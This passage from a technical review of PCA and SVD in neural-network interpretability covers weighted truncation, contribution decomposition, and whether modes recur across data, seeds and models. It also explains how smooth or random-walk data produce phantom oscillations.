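Variance also depends on the inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used dimensionality reduction and other tools to simplify parts of small transformers. The simplified models matched the originals well on familiar kinds of data and less well on systematically different data. One would expect this if some directions barely vary in the familiar data. For instance, a direction that tracks how deeply brackets are nested would look dispensable in texts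 that never nest them, and removing it would hurt performance only on texts that do. The study covered a limited range of tasks and simplified one component at a time, such as a single attention head. The researchers expect that simplifying a whole circuit might widen the gap.

### Ranking components by their effect

One remedy is to scale the matrix before computing the SVD so that the error being minimized reflects the task. Hsu and colleagues did this with Fisher information, which they estimated as the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to each weight. They summed these values over each row of a matrix, multiplied the row by the square root of its sum, truncated the SVD of the scaled matrix, and then divided the rows by the same factors.

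For example, a diagonal matrix might have entries 3 and 1, with row importances of 0.01 and 1. Ordinary SVD would keep the first mode, but the weighted matrix has entries 0.3 and 1, so the weighted method would keep the second.

With a third of the modes kept, BERT's average score was 59.4 with the weighted method and 42.9 with plain SVD. After further training, the scores were 82.2 and 80.1 respectively. The weighted method scored higher even though it did not reproduce the original weights more closely. *Generalized Fisher-Weighted SVD* (2025) extends the method to account for correlations between weights, and tests this on BERT, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. *Compressing What Matters* (2026) also criticizes plain SVD for treating all weights as equally important.

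Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, replace the activations themselves with a measure of what each activation does to the output. The simplest version multiplies a hidden unit's activation h by the gradient of the output y:

c = h · ∂y/∂h

This can fail when units are redundant. Suppose the output y is h₁ + h₂, capped at 1, and both units are at 1. A small change in either has no effect, so both gradients are zero, although switching off both units would reduce y from 1 to 0. Melander's group mainly used integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a neutral starting point. If both units rise together from 0, the gradients are 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Each unit gets a contribution of 0.5, and the two add up to the output.

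They applied this to ResNet-50, a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. Its channels are groups of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in an image. For each of 50,000 images, they calculated every channel's contribution to the score of the top-ranked class. They then trained an SAE on the positive contributions to find sets of channels that act together. (The paper calls these sets modes, but they are entries in a learned dictionary and not singular vectors.)

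For comparison, they trained the same kind of SAE on the activations. The two SAEs reconstructed their data almost equally well, with average R² values of 0.85 for contributions and 0.84 for activations. The sets found from contributions correlated more strongly with particular classes, especially in the middle layers. Some of this advantage arises because the contributions already include the gradient of the score for one class.

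The intervention tests are more informative. For each class, Melander and colleagues found the set that correlated best with it and removed the channels with the largest weights in that set. They could disable recognition of the class by removing fewer channels when they chose them by contribution rather than activation. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When they instead kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows but little else. In a vision transformer, contributions again worked better than activations, but the interventions were less effective than in ResNet-50. For language models, they have so far analysed only how the method scales.

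The idea also works for singular vectors. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to a matrix's result Wx, the contribution of mode i for that input is approximately

cᵢ = σᵢ(vᵢᵀx)(gᵀuᵢ)

and the contributions of all modes add up to gᵀWx. This combines the strength of the mode, how much of its input direction is present, and how much the rest of the network responds to its output direction. The signs matter when several modes go at once. The 100 weak modes in the earlier example would each rank near the bottom by the size of their contribution, but their sum of 3 would show that they cannot all go.

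### When truncation is safe

Truncation is safe for a particular use if removing all the planned components at once leaves the model's outputs nearly unchanged across the full range of inputs in that use. Neither the share of variance kept nor the noise edge can establish this.

The test should use the final model, after any fine-tuning, and data that played no part in choosing the cutoff. It should compare the probabilities that the original and truncated models give to each answer, because the model can change in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. With LASER, GPT-J's accuracy at identifying gender in short biographies rose from 70.9% to 97.5%, but its loss also rose, from 3.86 to 4.20. The data should include rare cases, unfamiliar kinds of text, and tests of any behaviour that fine-tuning was supposed to add, such as refusing harmful requests. Passing only after further training shows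 that the truncated model could relearn what it had lost, and doesn't establish that the discarded modes were noise.

A researcher who only wants to interpret the strong modes can set the weak ones aside without deleting them. But before claiming that the strong modes explain a behaviour, the researcher still has to check that the model shows that behaviour when only those modes remain.

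## Do the same modes return in new data, new runs and new models?

A mode may reflect the texts a researcher happened to choose, the seed of one training run, or one particular model. Researchers can test for this by looking for the same mode in the same network on new texts, in a network retrained from a new seed, and in separately developed models. In experiments so far, subspaces have recurred more reliably than individual vectors, and some structure recurs only after a rotation aligns the coordinates of two networks.

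### New inputs to the same network

New texts change the covariance matrix of the activations slightly. How far this rotates a PC depends on the gap between its variance and those of its neighbours. Take a symmetric 2 by 2 matrix with 10 and 9.9 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whose eigenvectors lie along the axes. Suppose that new data change both off-diagonal entries to 0.1. With diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entry b, the eigenvectors make an angle θ with the axes, where

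tan 2θ = 2b/(a − c)

Here tan 2θ is 0.2/0.1 = 2, so the eigenvectors rotate by about 32 degrees. If the diagonal entries were 10 and 5, the same change would rotate them by only about 1 degree. The eigenvalues barely change, from 10 and 9.9 to 10.06 and 9.84, so a scree plot would look almost the same despite the rotation.

The Davis–Kahan theorem generalises this to larger matrices and to subspaces. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, use a version that compares a covariance matrix S with a changed version S̃:

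‖P̃ₖ − Pₖ‖ ≤ (2/γₖ) ‖S̃ − S‖

Pₖ and P̃ₖ project onto the top k eigenvectors of S and S̃, γₖ is the gap between the kth and (k+1)th eigenvalues of S, and ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. The left side equals the sine of the largest angle between the old and new subspaces. The change in the example has size 0.1, so with a gap of 5 the sine is at most 0.04 and the angle at most about 2.3 degrees. With a gap of 0.1, the bound is 2, which tells us nothing because no sine exceeds 1.

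The only gap in the bound is between the eigenvalues inside the subspace and those outside it, so a subspace can be stable while the axes inside it are not. If we add a third direction with eigenvalue 1 to the first example and change all the off-diagonal entries to 0.1, the top two eigenvectors still rotate by about 32 degrees within their plane, but the plane tilts by less than 1 degree.

A similar calculation shows how much data a PC needs. For n independent samples from a normal distribution, sampling error typically mixes two PCs with variances λ₁ and λ₂ by an angle of about

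√(λ₁λ₂/n) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

in radians. If one variance is twice the other, about 200 samples bring the angle down to 0.1, or 6 degrees. If they differ by 1%, the same accuracy takes about a million samples. Tokens from the same passage are not independent, so a language model needs more tokens than this.

Changing the kind of text changes the true covariance, so collecting more text of the same kind cannot correct for it. In human gene expression data, for example, the fourth PC depended on the share of liver samples, regardless of the total number of samples. Comparing two random halves of one collection therefore tests only sampling error. Comparing news with fiction, or code with conversation, is a harder test.

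New inputs don't change a weight matrix, but further training or rounding does. Even small changes could alter the token lists that Millidge and Black derived from GPT-2, because many singular values of the OV matrices were close together. Suppose a head has 64 nonzero singular values, evenly spaced between 9 and 11. Neighbouring values differ by about 0.03, so a change of size 0.1 could thoroughly mix neighbouring vectors and blend their token lists. But the smallest of these values is 9 above zero, so the 64-dimensional space that the head writes to would tilt by no more than about a degree. The space as a whole would therefore keep its themes, even though the list for an individual vector, such as the fifth, might change. Checking the gaps numerically is safer than reading them from a plot, because a logarithmic axis that extends down to rounding error can make very different nonzero values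 look equal.

### Comparing networks with different coordinates

Two training runs assign their hidden coordinates independently, so the fifth neuron in one network has no special relation to the fifth neuron in the other. Reordering a layer's neurons, along with the weights that connect to them, doesn't change the network's output. A low cosine between hidden singular vectors from two seeds is therefore weak evidence that the two networks learned different modes.

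Some singular vectors can be compared entry by entry between two networks. If both networks receive the same inputs, the left singular vectors of their activation matrices have one entry per input. The input-side singular vectors of their first-layer weight matrices also share coordinates, since the input format is the same.

Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces agree when they share coordinates. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. Each later angle is between the closest pair whose directions are orthogonal to those already chosen from the same subspace. If the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases of the subspaces, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of these angles.

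Large subspaces overlap by chance. The average squared cosine between two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space is k/d. Two random 60-dimensional subspaces of a 194-dimensional space therefore have a typical cosine of √(60/194), or about 0.56.

For hidden layers, Procrustes alignment first looks for a rotation that makes the coordinates match. If Z_A and Z_B hold the activations of two networks on the same inputs, it finds the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

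‖Z_A R − Z_B‖²

Rotating Z_A doesn't change the sum of its squared entries, so the best rotation R is the one that maximises the sum of the products of matching entries in Z_A R and Z_B. If the SVD of Z_AᵀZ_B is USVᵀ, that rotation is R = UVᵀ.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids fitting a rotation. It compares the two tables of inner products between inputs, ZZᵀ, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, define linear CKA as the cosine between the two centred tables, treated as long vectors. In terms of modes, this is

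CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢᵀwⱼ)² / √(Σλᵢ² · Σμⱼ²)

where λᵢ and uᵢ are the PC variances and left singular vectors of one network, and μⱼ and wⱼ are those of the other. CKA thus measures whether the networks' strongest patterns over the inputs agree.

CKA weights components by their variances, so massive activations can dominate the score. Suppose PC1 holds 97% of the variance in both networks and separates the same few tokens from the rest. Even if the other components are unrelated, CKA is at least 0.97²/(0.97² + 0.03²), or about 0.999. Shi and colleagues limit this effect by scaling every activation vector to length one before comparing models.

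Another measure, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), keeps enough PCs in each network to reach a set share of the variance, often 99%. It then finds pairs of directions, one from each network, whose values over the inputs correlate most strongly. These correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the spans of the kept left singular vectors, so the variances no longer act as weights, though they still determine which PCs are compared. In a layer where PC1 holds 99.7% of the variance, a 99% cutoff would keep only PC1.

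### New seeds on the same task

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, compared seeds using 15 networks, each with a single hidden layer of 128 units. The networks learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97, a task with a known solution. Networks often show grokking on such tasks, meaning they memorise the training examples long before they can answer new ones.

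The first layer took two lists of 97 entries as input, each with a 1 at the position of one number and 0 elsewhere, so the input directions could be compared directly across networks. The top 60 input directions in one network overlapped with those in another no more than random subspaces would. The mean cosine of the principal angles was 0.466, compared with 0.487 for random subspaces. However, about six of the 60 directions in each pair of networks had a close counterpart (a cosine above 0.9), compared with 1.4 expected by chance.

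The subspaces probably differ because the task is symmetric. The networks represent numbers with waves of 48 possible frequencies, and each seed emphasised different ones. Every number is equally common, so the inputs vary equally in almost all directions. Multiplying every number by the same constant also turns one frequency into another without changing the rules of addition. The data therefore don't favour any frequency, and the random starting weights determine which ones a network uses. But in the word-embedding models that Karkada and colleagues studied, the word statistics favoured some eigenvectors over others, so the data determined which ones the models learned first.

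Mehendale and Chopra then tested whether the hidden layers agreed up to a rotation. They fitted a Procrustes rotation on one network's training inputs, applied it to that network's hidden activations on new inputs, and passed the result to another network's output weights.

| Source of the hidden activations | Rotation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Another seed, same task | Fitted | 95.8% |
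| Another seed, same task | None | 1.0% |
| Another seed, same task | Random | 0.9% |
| Untrained network | Fitted | 0.6% |
| Network trained on random answers | Fitted | 0.7% |
| Network trained on multiplication | Fitted | 1.4% |

Guessing would give about 1%. The rotation failed for every network that had not learned the same task. These controls matter because a rotation in 128 dimensions has 8,128 adjustable numbers, which might have been enough to fit any two networks to each other.

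The networks share the part of the representation that determines the answer, but the result doesn't show that their hidden layers have the same geometry overall. CKA, which is unaffected by rotations, was only 0.096 between trained seeds, lower than the 0.142 between two untrained networks. Much of the variation that CKA measures probably doesn't affect the output. Some agreement in the shared part is expected, because both networks must separate the same 97 answers in a way that linear output weights can use.

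A rotation may also be too restrictive for other networks that solve this task. Mehendale and Chopra also trained one-layer transformers, whose embeddings had 90% of their power in about four frequencies. If two seeds each led to a random four of the 48 frequencies, they would share none about 70% of the time. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the 97 numbers, and no rotation of the hidden space turns one into the other, so two networks with no frequencies in common could use the same method without sharing any modes.

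The leading subspace can change within one run while the answers stay the same. All 15 networks with a single hidden layer reached 100% test accuracy by step 15,000. Their top 89 hidden directions then had a mean cosine of 0.875 with those at the end of training. The mean cosine rose to 0.983 by step 50,000. The random baseline is high, at 0.773, because any two 89-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space share at least 50 dimensions.

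### Seeds of the decomposition method

Researchers who study the stability of SAEs usually keep the language model fixed and retrain only the SAE. The activations stay the same, so differences between the results come from the method. Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same model and data with different seeds can learn substantially different features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on activations from the seventh layer of GPT-2. They chose one SAE as a reference and counted how many of the other 95 had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, for each of its features. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few features were near that average. Many recurred in almost every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

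The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. They also tended to respond to surface details. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to offset their lower frequency.

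This seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that PC1 made the 50 top-ranked features especially unstable. But Gerasimov and colleagues sampled from all stable and unstable features, and the two studies may also have prepared the activations differently.

Gerasimov and colleagues computed the leading singular vectors of the unstable features in one dictionary and found that these captured the unstable features of other dictionaries nearly as well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one dictionary from their directions alone worked about as well on another. They suggest that SAEs trained with different seeds often learn different axes for the same region, much as SVD can return any axes within a degenerate subspace. They reproduced this effect in artificial data whose true features lay in a low-dimensional subspace. The SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual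 features.

However, the shared region is large. The effective rank of the unstable features, a measure of how many directions they span, was 59% to 65% of the number of dimensions. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size, so the overlap between seeds needs to be compared with what chance would produce. Stable features span even more of the space, with an effective rank of about 80% of the number of dimensions.

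Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features of several SAEs, removed duplicates, and initialized a new dictionary with the features most likely to recur. After brief training, this dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Some of its features became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that unstable directions can still help with reconstruction.

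An SVD of a given weight matrix needs no training, so it returns the same modes every time, apart from arbitrary signs and degenerate subspaces. This repeatability comes from the requirement that the vectors be orthogonal, which the network's own features may not satisfy. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, drop the requirement. Their method, parameter decomposition, also writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, but allows more parts than the matrix has rows or columns:

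W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Infinitely many sums of this kind give the same matrix, so the method uses other criteria to choose between them. The parts and a remainder term must add up to the original weights. As few parts as possible should be necessary for any one input, and removing any combination of the unnecessary parts should leave the output nearly unchanged. Training actively searches for combinations whose removal does change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and report that the parts were highly interpretable.

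None of these criteria requires two runs to find the same parts. If two runs did agree, that would suggest that the criteria determine a unique answer. The ablations test whether that answer describes the network correctly, which agreement between runs would not show.

### Do different models share a weight subspace?

Kaushik and colleagues analysed more than 1,200 models and make a much broader claim, that networks with the same architecture converge to shared, low-dimensional weight subspaces, largely regardless of their starting weights and training data. For each layer, they stacked the weights of many models, subtracted a mean, and kept the leading components. They then projected a model's weights onto these components and tested whether the model still worked.

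With 16 components per layer, average accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 87.8% for five vision transformers that had not contributed to the components. A second test used 500 adapters for Mistral-7B. An adapter is a small, low-rank change to a model's weights, trained for a new task while the original weights stay fixed. On nine tasks left out of the analysis, the original adapters scored 73.7 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. Versions rebuilt from the components of 50 other adapters scored 55.8, and versions rebuilt from the components of 450 scored 72.3.

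If about 16 directions held nearly everything that matters, 50 adapters should be enough to estimate them well, because each adapter has rank 16 and together they supply 800 vectors for every matrix. The large improvement with more adapters suggests that less common directions also matter.

Shared starting weights could explain much of the agreement. All 500 Mistral adapters modify the same base model, and the 50 LLaMA models are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B. Many of the 177 GPT-2 models are variants of a single system, GPT2SP, for different software projects. The paper describes the vision transformers as having varied starting weights, but people who publish such models often begin from the same released checkpoint.

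In the simplest version of the method, PCA on the pooled rows of all the matrices, the researchers subtract only one average per column, which leaves most of a shared starting matrix in place. If 500 models start from the same matrix and fine-tuning changes each by 5% of its norm, the changes make up only about 0.25% of the total sum of squares. The "universal" components would then be almost exactly the singular vectors of the starting matrix. Subtracting each weight's average over all models instead would remove the starting matrix.

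Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure departs from their theory here, and they present the theory as motivation rather than proof. The theory also gives a reason to expect models fine-tuned from the same starting weights to change in similar ways. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, each update is a combination of the gradients of the model's output at the starting weights, and all the models share these gradients.

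Models trained from random starting weights provide a better test. Kaushik and colleagues used nine such ResNet-50 image networks, trained on data sets that included faces, scenes, digits and medical scans. They rebuilt each of five networks with components computed only from the other eight. The original networks had an average accuracy of 81.0%. The rebuilt networks averaged 77.9% when the components held 80% of the variance and 56.7% when they held 60%.

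But these components describe something much simpler than the modes of a whole weight matrix. A convolutional layer uses small grids of weights, called kernels, to combine neighbouring positions in an image. The researchers treated each kernel as a separate vector, so a 3 by 3 kernel was a list of nine numbers. Most convolutions in ResNet-50 have 1 by 1 kernels, which are single numbers with no spatial pattern to compress. The experiment therefore shows that different networks use similar small spatial patterns, such as smooth patches or edges, but not that they combine their hundreds of channels in similar directions. A useful control would replace the learned components with a fixed set of smooth patterns.

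The tests on image generators used spatial kernels too, and some of those models were fine-tuned. The researchers also rebuilt 20 independently trained generators of 3D shapes from components that held 95% of the variance. The average distance between the generated and true shapes rose from 0.051 to 0.087, with large differences between models.

The paper also gives conditions under which two networks trained from scratch on the same kind of data must have similar weight subspaces. One condition is that similar subspaces in one layer lead to similar input covariances in the next. Networks trained from independent seeds can easily violate this condition because their neurons may be ordered differently. Reordering the first layer's neurons doesn't change which input directions the layer responds to, but it rearranges the covariance of the second layer's inputs. The hidden coordinates would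 have to be aligned before the theorem could apply to ordinary networks.

### Do different models share a geometry?

Models with different architectures have no common weight space, but researchers can compare how the models represent the same inputs. Lu and colleagues, for example, correlated the positions of the same roles along PC1 in three chatbots. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation, even when some learn from images and others from text. Their evidence was that an input's nearest neighbours overlap more between more capable models.

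Later studies of the same question reached different conclusions, partly because, Shi and colleagues argue, some used stricter criteria than others. For example, if the distances between inputs in one model are an increasing function of those in another, every input has the same nearest neighbours in both models, but their CKA can be well below 1. Shared neighbours are therefore weak evidence that the models share PCs, because PCs depend on the distances themselves.

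Neighbour overlap between models also depends on the number of inputs. With ten neighbours per input, a larger test set brings those neighbours closer together, so the models have to match on finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of a reported collapse in overlap on larger test sets to this effect.

The correction for chance can also change the result. One study corrected CKA by comparing it with scores for randomly paired inputs, and the increase with model size largely disappeared. Shi and colleagues found that this can happen because the study used the highest score over all pairs of layers, and the highest score expected by chance also depends on the models. For one family of LLaMA models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they used a fixed layer instead of the best pair, the corrected trend kept its sign, so they consider it an open question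 whether the overall geometry converges.

Two successful networks also need not agree up to a rotation. Shi and colleagues study a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one matrix and rebuilds it with another. If it compresses x to z, it could instead compress x to Az, for any invertible matrix A, and produce the same output by undoing A when rebuilding. But A might stretch some directions and shrink others, which would change the distances between the compressed inputs.

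The training procedure determines which A a network learns. Suppose the original compression and rebuilding matrices are orthonormal, and training adds a small penalty on the squared weights. If A scales a direction by a factor s, the penalty on that direction is proportional to s² + 1/s², which is smallest when s = 1. The penalty therefore favours a pure rotation, and two runs would then give the same distances. Without the penalty, two runs could rebuild their inputs equally well and still have different PCs. Shi and colleagues confirmed the main predictions of their theory in the simple models it describes, but results from ordinary trained networks contradicted several of those predictions.

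### Which object is stable

For one network and one kind of text, a PC should recur if its variance is well separated from those of its neighbours and there are enough independent samples. If several PCs have similar variances, only the subspace they span should recur, and only if their variances are well separated from those of the other PCs. The addition experiment supports a shared geometry between seeds, up to rotation, only for the part of the hidden layer that determines the answer. There is not yet good evidence that separately trained language models share a weight subspace for reasons other than common starting weights.

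Recurrence is a poor test of whether a mode means anything. A dominant PC1 recurs across many language models but carries little information about the text. The frequencies in the addition networks differ from seed to seed, but each network needs its own frequencies to compute the answer.

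## When is a wave-like component an artefact?

Wave-like components appear in almost any data recorded in order, because PCA turns gradual change into sines and cosines. Shinn (2023, *PNAS*) named these components phantom oscillations and showed that they appear even when nothing in the data oscillates. They are a risk in neural network research wherever the data have an order, such as training steps, layers or token positions.

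### Why smooth data produce waves

Suppose a table holds many series, each measured at N equally spaced times, and the covariance between times s and t depends only on the gap between them, c(s − t). To make the algebra exact, let the last time join up with the first, as on a clock face. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the wave cos ωt, where ω is 2πk/N for a whole number k, gives

Σₜ c(s − t) cos ωt = cos ωs · Σᵤ c(u) cos ωu

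The right side is the same wave times a number, so the wave is an eigenvector and the number is its variance. The wave sin ωt has the same variance, so the components come in pairs. If the covariance falls off gradually with the gap, the slowest waves have the most variance. A series whose ends don't join gives similar waves, but not in exact pairs. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the same link between principal components and waves for physical systems on a regular grid.

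For example, we can arrange four independent random numbers with variance 1 in a ring and add each number to the one after it. Each sum has variance 2, neighbouring sums have covariance 1, and opposite sums have covariance 0. The covariance matrix of the sums has eigenvalue 4 for the flat pattern (1,1,1,1), eigenvalue 2 for both the cosine (1,0,−1,0) and the sine (0,1,0,−1), and eigenvalue 0 for the fastest wave (1,−1,1,−1), which the smoothing removes. The sine and cosine components come from the smoothing alone, because the original numbers were independent.

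Shifts in time have a similar effect. The blogger Konstantin (2012) took one random signal of 250 values, made 1,000 copies, and shifted each by a random amount. PCA of the copies gave sines and cosines, because random shifts make the covariance depend only on the gap. Small shifts are enough to produce something that looks like a cycle. If every series contains the same pulse g(t), but a little early or late by δ, then

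g(t − δ) ≈ g(t) − δg′(t)

Subtracting the mean removes g(t) and leaves the slope g′(t) as the leading component. For a single hump, the slope is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, so it resembles one cycle of a wave.

In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that very different data sets can have similar PCs. They illustrate this with three sets of points that have the same PCs: a single cloud, several overlapping clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. More flexible methods can find structure that PCA misses, but they can also show structure that isn't there. One of them, jPCA, is designed to detect rotations in neural recordings and has found them where none existed.

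### The components of a random walk

In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular to each other and nearly equal in length. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out what PCA does to such a walk.

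Let the n positions be the rows of a centred matrix X. The patterns over time are the eigenvectors of XXᵀ. For patterns with mean zero, XXᵀ reverses a simple operation, which doubles each value in a series and subtracts its two neighbours. Applied to a cosine, this operation gives

2 cos ωt − cos ω(t − 1) − cos ω(t + 1) = 2(1 − cos ω) cos ωt

so cosines are eigenvectors of both. The two ends of the walk restrict ω to πk/n, which means that component k completes k half-waves over the walk. Its variance is proportional to 1/(2(1 − cos ω)), or about n²/(π²k²) when k is small. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, component k holds a share of

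6/(π²k²)

of the variance. This is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The first two together hold 76%, which the paper rounds up to about 80%, and the first 12 hold 95%.

PC1 is half a cosine wave, which runs steadily from one extreme to the other, and PC2 is a full wave, which turns back in the middle. Plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Plots of one wave against another are called Lissajous curves. In *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (2008), the geneticists Novembre and Stephens thank a colleague for pointing out the connection to Lissajous curves.

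A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves. The essay *the purposeful drunkard* shows how the effect grows with dimension. A walk in 5 dimensions still looks random when plotted on its first two PCs. In 25 dimensions a pattern begins to appear, and in 500 the walk seems to follow a directed path.

### Training steps, layers and token positions

Researchers often visualize a training run by plotting the first two PCs of the saved weights. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein did this for a ResNet-50 trained for 150,000 steps, first projecting its roughly 25 million weights onto 30,000 random directions. The plots from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk. The variance also fell from one PC to the next much as it does for a random walk, except that PC1 held a larger share, particularly at the end of training. A steady drift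 in one direction would have this effect.

The resemblance to a random walk means that a smooth curve on such a plot isn't evidence of orderly learning. It doesn't mean that training is aimless, since the network ended with 71% accuracy on validation images. A small number of components isn't evidence of orderly learning either. Xu recovered most of a model's accuracy from two to six components of its training path, but the same number of components would capture 76% to 91% of a random walk's variance.

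A simpler linear classifier behaved differently. By the middle of its training, its variances looked more like those of a random walk with a pull towards a fixed point:

xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

where ξₜ is the random step and α the strength of the pull. With α = 0.01 and steps of length one, the walk first spreads out freely for about 1/(α(2 − α)), or 50, steps. It then stays about √50, or 7, units from the fixed point, and in a high-dimensional space it practically never returns. If the pull is weaker in some directions than in others, those directions come to dominate the PCs. The leading PCs of a training path may therefore show where the loss is flattest, and not which changes mattered most.

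The same problem arises across the layers of a transformer, because each layer adds its update to the residual stream. If the updates were unrelated random vectors of similar length, the stream would follow a random walk from layer to layer. PC1 would change steadily with depth, and PC2 would peak in the middle layers and then fall. According to *the purposeful drunkard*, people have interpreted such a pair of curves as one behaviour that develops with depth and another that peaks midway.

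For token positions, the risk of an artefact depends on the analysis. If someone averages the activations at each position over many texts, and nearby positions have similar averages, PCA will probably return waves over position. These waves show that the averages change gradually, but they don't establish that the model tracks something periodic.

### Turning points that carry information

A curve of this kind can still be informative. In a comment on the essay, a researcher argues that when a process develops in stages, PC1 tends to track how far it has developed. PC2 then tends to reverse direction at the midpoint of that development, which can be far from the midpoint in time. The commenter had proved only part of this and advises treating it with caution.

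Suppose a network's weights move in random steps, making half of their total squared movement in the first 100 steps of training and the other half in the next 900. If a researcher saves the weights after equal amounts of squared movement, the saved copies follow an ordinary random walk, and PC2 turns halfway through them, at step 100. The turning point reflects a real slowdown in training, but it doesn't show that the network began to learn something different, since the steps were random throughout.

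Other measurements are needed to tell whether a wave-like component is an artefact. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applied PCA jointly to the training paths of a family of transformers, using the models' outputs instead of their weights. The paper cautions against overinterpreting turning points, and accepts one of them only because the loss on unfamiliar kinds of data also supports it.

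*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) finds the boundaries between stages without PCA, by looking for plateaus in the local learning coefficient, a measure of the shape of the loss around the current weights. This method has weaknesses too, because the boundaries depend on how often the researchers save the weights, how much they smooth the curve, and whether they measure its slope against time or the logarithm of time. A turning point in PC2 that coincided with a plateau would still be better evidence of a stage boundary than either alone.

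### The yeast cycle reconsidered

By this standard, the evidence from the two yeast data sets that Alter and colleagues analysed is not equally strong. In the first, the fitted period equals the length of the recording. The second component of a random walk always has this same period, so smooth drift could produce a similar wave.

Drift would not explain the whole result, though. The first two components of a random walk are half a wave and a full wave, and the first has four times the variance of the second. The two yeast modes had the same period and almost equal strength, which suggests that expression ended close to where it began, as it should after one cycle. This comparison is rough, because the filtering and normalisation also changed each mode's share of the variance. A recording of a single cycle is also not enough to establish that the pattern repeats, because a one-off sequence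 of gene activity that happened to end near its starting state would look much the same.

The main evidence for a real cycle comes from the second data set, which covered about two cycles. In a random walk, the wave that completes two cycles is the fourth component, after three slower waves, and it explains less than 4% of the variance. In the yeast data, the two cyclic modes were among the top three, and each explained about 20%. The samples with an overactive CLN3 or CLB2 gene are even stronger evidence. They were not part of the time series, so smoothness over time can't explain why the two genes had opposite effects on the sine.

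### When the data really are symmetric

Language models represent the months of the year in a circle, and here the waves reflect the real cycle of the months. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to how often words occur together. After adjusting for how common each month is, how often two months occur together depends, to a good approximation, only on the interval between them. In Karkada's earlier theory, the leading eigenvectors of the matrix M determine the word vectors. The part of M that covers the months has the same form as the covariance on a clock face, so its eigenvectors are pairs of sines and cosines, and the leading pair places the months in a circle. The predicted shapes matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

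The months form a closed circle because December leads back to January, so the closure reflects the calendar rather than where a recording stopped. Historical years have no such link between the last and the first. Their similarity also falls with distance, but each component has its own frequency, and plotting two of them gives an open Lissajous curve much like that of a random walk. A linear readout can still recover the year from the components, and each faster wave makes the estimate more precise. But it would be a mistake to give PC2 a meaning of its own, such as a property that the earliest and latest years share.

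The researchers also removed every sentence that named two months. The circle still appeared in embeddings with a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year. If "snow" often appears near both "December" and "January", the two months can get similar vectors even if they never occur in the same sentence.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from shifts to other symmetries, such as rotations of a sphere. The extended theory recovers the circle of months and also accounts for a spherical arrangement of stars and other celestial objects in language models.

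Symmetry explains why a circle exists, but not whether the model uses it. Simple word embeddings contain the circle of months, although they are not trained to calculate which month comes five months after November. A language model might use the circle for such calculations, but only an intervention on its activations could show that it does.

The frequencies of the components help to separate these cases. A circle needs two components with the same frequency. In a network trained on modular addition, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that PC3 and PC4 both had frequency 8 and formed a circle, while PC1 had frequency 35 and formed a Lissajous curve with PC3. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes the usual signature of phantom oscillations as a different frequency for each component, with more variance in the slower ones.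 It argues that its own network, trained on properties of atomic nuclei, doesn't fit this pattern, partly because the leading components separate even from odd numbers of protons. That is a good argument, because a pattern that alternates at every step is far from smooth. Two components with the same frequency are weaker evidence of a real cycle, because Konstantin's shifted copies of a random signal also produce such pairs.

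### Tests against equally smooth noise

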